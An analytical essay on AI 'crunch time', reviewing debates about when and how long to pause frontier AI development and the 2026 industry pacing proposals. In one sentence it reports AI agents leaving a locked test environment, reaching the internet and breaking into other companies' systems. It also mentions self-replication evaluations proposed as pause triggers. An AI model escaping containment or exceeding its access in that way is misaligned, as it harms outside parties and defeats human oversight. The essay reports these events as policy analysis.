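A lab can use up its lead only once, and by 2026 the leads were a few months at most. Stein-Perlman's advice to save the lead for the critical period works only if somebody recognises when that period has begun and labs or governments can slow down then.

### Knowing when it has begun

In a footnote to *How to think about slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman wrote in September 2023 that crunch time had not begun. He expected that people could predict it "decently well" about a year ahead, by noticing that AI systems had nearly dangerous capabilities, but he didn't list those capabilities. One commenter would have been more inclined to agree if someone had listed criteria that had not yet been met but very likely would be before dangerous systems arrived. It is hard to satisfy both conditions. A criterion such as AI doing all of a lab's research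 unaided may be met too late to serve as a warning, and GPT-4 had already met an easier one, writing working code.

Greg Colbourn replied that crunch time had already begun, "doubly so" since GPT-4, and asked which of Stein-Perlman's predictors had not yet been triggered. He saw some chance that the next generation of models would be critical. Stein-Perlman answered that crunch time did not seem to have begun, judging by how productive alignment research had become.

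The two were partly answering different questions. Colbourn wanted to know when to start acting, and even a small chance of extinction can justify acting early. But OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 now looks too early a date for crunch time, because labs have since released several generations of stronger models without an existential catastrophe.

The critical period may also have no clear beginning. Another commenter on the subject guessed that things would mostly get steadily "more crunch-like" as progress accelerated. In that case people would have to decide how much to slow at each stage, and a single announcement that crunch time had started would be of little use.

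### Whether slowing gets easier

Stein-Perlman expected greater awareness of the risk to make slowing easier near the end, and stronger incentives, momentum and crowding to make it harder. He did not say which effect would be larger. In April 2023 he also mentioned that slowing might require time-consuming steps that have to be done one after another.

Inspectors cannot check a limit on training until somebody has worked out how to measure it, and a legislature cannot pass a bill until somebody has drafted it. If those steps take three years, a year's warning is too short, even if everyone is frightened by then.

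Stein-Perlman expected alarming events to help on the whole, but he noted that a slowdown could reduce concern, because predictions of doom would go unfulfilled for longer.

Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, is more pessimistic about waiting to pause. AI that can do most jobs will be worth so much that companies will lobby hard to continue. AI that helps with safety research will also help people improve AI, perhaps in secret and with few staff, which makes a pause harder to enforce. Dickens also doubts that a leading lab would slow down and give up its lead in the critical period. Its managers would have to sacrifice profit to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and would be under great pressure to believe it was unlikely. If he is right that the lab will never use its lead this way, saving the lead achieves nothing. His main counterpoint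 is that the public already dislikes AI, and may dislike it enough to force a pause if it starts taking people's jobs.

### Deciding when to pause and for how long

After the September 2023 debate, the blogger Scott Alexander sorted the proposals into five groups in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He called one the surgical pause, and wrote that he had tried to include Stein-Perlman's points in it. Under this proposal, the pause should start just before dangerous AI is built, when researchers have the best models to study, and end just before a less careful rival catches up. For example, if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. In theory the leading lab could do this alone, since it would be using up its own lead.

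Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how long the lead is. Supporters of the surgical pause suggest being very conservative about both. But a lab that did this would start its pause early because the danger might be close, and keep it short because its lead might be small, so the pause could end long before the dangerous system exists. Suppose a lab thinks dangerous AI could be anywhere from a month to two years of work away, and counts on only six months of lead, so it pauses immediately for six months. If two years of work remained, it must now do that work with much less of a lead, or none.

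An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, whom Alexander also cited, wanted the pause to start when a model reached a set score on standard evaluations. Regulators would then require the developer to stop improving the model. For example, a model might trigger the pause by completing 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. The developer could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise. The researcher expected wide support because companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing. The researcher also expected a longer pause, because the evidence of danger would be stronger by then. The researcher agreed with Stein-Perlman's September post and found it very similar to this argument.

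A test of this kind would supply the criteria the commenter had asked for, but not the institutions. One reply pointed out that even nuclear arms treaties between two countries take years to reach the negotiation stage and then three or four more to negotiate. Governments would have to begin talks well before any model reached the trigger.

Matthew Barnett doubted that anyone could control how long a pause lasts. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would adopt legal restrictions with no fixed end date that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. Temporary bans sometimes end, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research did. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

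Barnett thought governments would extend an AI pause by default because developers have no way to prove a new system safe, and because restarting would look more dangerous every year as unused computing power accumulated. A conditional pause could also be extended for the first reason if ending it requires proof of safety.

In a comment on *Slowing AI: Crunch time*, another reader proposed research, well in advance, on how to hold crunch time in a stable state "for a very long time". The world would then have powerful models to study and no critical system for years. Barnett feared something close to this, objecting that a long pause would delay AI's benefits to people now alive and that sustaining one for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

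His figures show why the state would be hard to hold. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, and by one estimate from computer vision, the amount needed for a given result halves every nine months. If both trends continued, a result that took a $1 billion training run at the start of the pause would cost $22 million to $31 million three years later. A ban on large training runs might slow the fall in the amount of computation needed. The anonymous researcher suggested also banning AI research and hardware improvements, which seemed much easier than building a police state.

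*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) records a more pessimistic view from a contributor to the group Anima Labs who writes as "antra". Antra thinks that politics would make it almost impossible to lift a pause, but that developers would be evading any limit on training within three or four years. The law would then hold back only the careful labs.

### The warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had left a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, about 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development,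 but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Stein-Perlman's prediction about awareness has therefore come true. In 2023 the best-known calls to slow down came mostly from outside the leading labs, but in 2026 many came from the people running them. His worry about steps that must happen one after another has also proved justified. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the world still had no way to slow frontier AI development as a whole.

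Stein-Perlman's expectation that people would recognise crunch time has held up less well. Nearly dangerous capabilities did attract attention, as he predicted, but experts drew different conclusions from the same events. In August, *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who thought it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier lab. Mowshowitz did not think things had reached that point, but he was "a lot less confident" about this than he had been two weeks earlier.

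They disagree about how dangerous the situation is, and the level of danger determines what a lab should do on its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the usual view, that everyone may be safer if all labs slow down, but any lab that slows alone loses. Irving rejected the comparison to a prisoner's dilemma. He argued that if continuing is dangerous enough, a lab does better to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and its example makes it easier for them to stop too. He added that whether this is true depends on the level of danger.

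The usual tests may also stop working when people need them most. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, notes that the evaluation group METR could not measure how long a model can work on its own once that time exceeded 13 hours. Hammond expects that once AI fully automates AI research, improvements that now take three to six months could come every day. A year of progress at today's pace would then take two to four days, so a warning that came a year's worth of progress ahead would be almost useless.

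OpenAI had promised to halt further development if a model reached its "critical" risk level, until strong safeguards were in place. According to Mowshowitz, the company invoked that level in August for a model called Astra. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it did not want an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release Astra soon. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta honour their past promises and pause. OpenAI's promise gave it wide discretion, because it judges for itself whether its safeguards are strong enough.

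Governments have been more willing to act than they were in 2023, so new windows of opportunity did open. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another model. Nolan also says the government's approach has few rules and little transparency, which fits Stein-Perlman's view that government action is "not obviously good".

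### How much slowing the labs will accept

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes an argument about timing very close to Stein-Perlman's, though he may not have taken it from him, since the idea was already common in 2022. Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, and believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

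Stein-Perlman's September definition of crunch time depends on how productive alignment research is. By that definition, Amodei is saying that crunch time has begun or is very near. He is well placed to know what researchers are learning, but his company also benefited from not slowing in 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

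Another common worry is that people will decide an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one. In 2026, one reader of this argument thought it might have been true of a pause in 2023 but was probably no longer true.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but wants to slow down during what he calls the "most treacherous stretch" of the journey. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

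In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström scornfully compared the new offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. He had compared the first essay to slowing to 50. He considers a case in which six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six voluntary waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks. The legal proposal's six waits of 60 to 90 days would total roughly 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei says would help. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because people and older models can continue the research during each wait. So the legal proposal might add a useful amount of time late in development, but the voluntary one adds very little.

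Other industry leaders have said they want to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* describes a far more ambitious plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. The plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 through a verified agreement between the US, China and other major powers. Its co-author Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the 2022 post on buying time, wants the final development to take many years, perhaps a decade, rather than one year. Of the proposals made in 2026, this comes closest to the reader's idea of holding crunch time stable.

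Money partly explains the gap between 14 days and more than a decade. Incentives and momentum have clearly grown, as Stein-Perlman predicted. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its small slowdown, but investors might react differently to a delay long enough for the company to lose its lead.

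Antitrust law may be another obstacle. In a footnote in April 2023, Stein-Perlman wrote that it might prohibit some coordination between labs, but he did not have a good sense of what it prohibited or what the labs believed about it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Such doubts could discourage labs from slowing together in crunch time, one of the scenarios Stein-Perlman had called "great". Hammond proposes a formal industry agreement with narrow antitrust exemptions, under which labs could also agree to delays.

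Outsiders may not be able to tell how close the end of AI development is. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies feared some of their unreleased models might never be safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options staff were debating: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited access, or no longer training stronger models.

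Stein-Perlman measured crunch time up to deployment, which is easiest to observe when a company releases a product. But a lab that uses an unreleased model to build its successor has already deployed it in a potentially dangerous way, and the public may not know the model exists. Giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, would help reveal this internal use, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.
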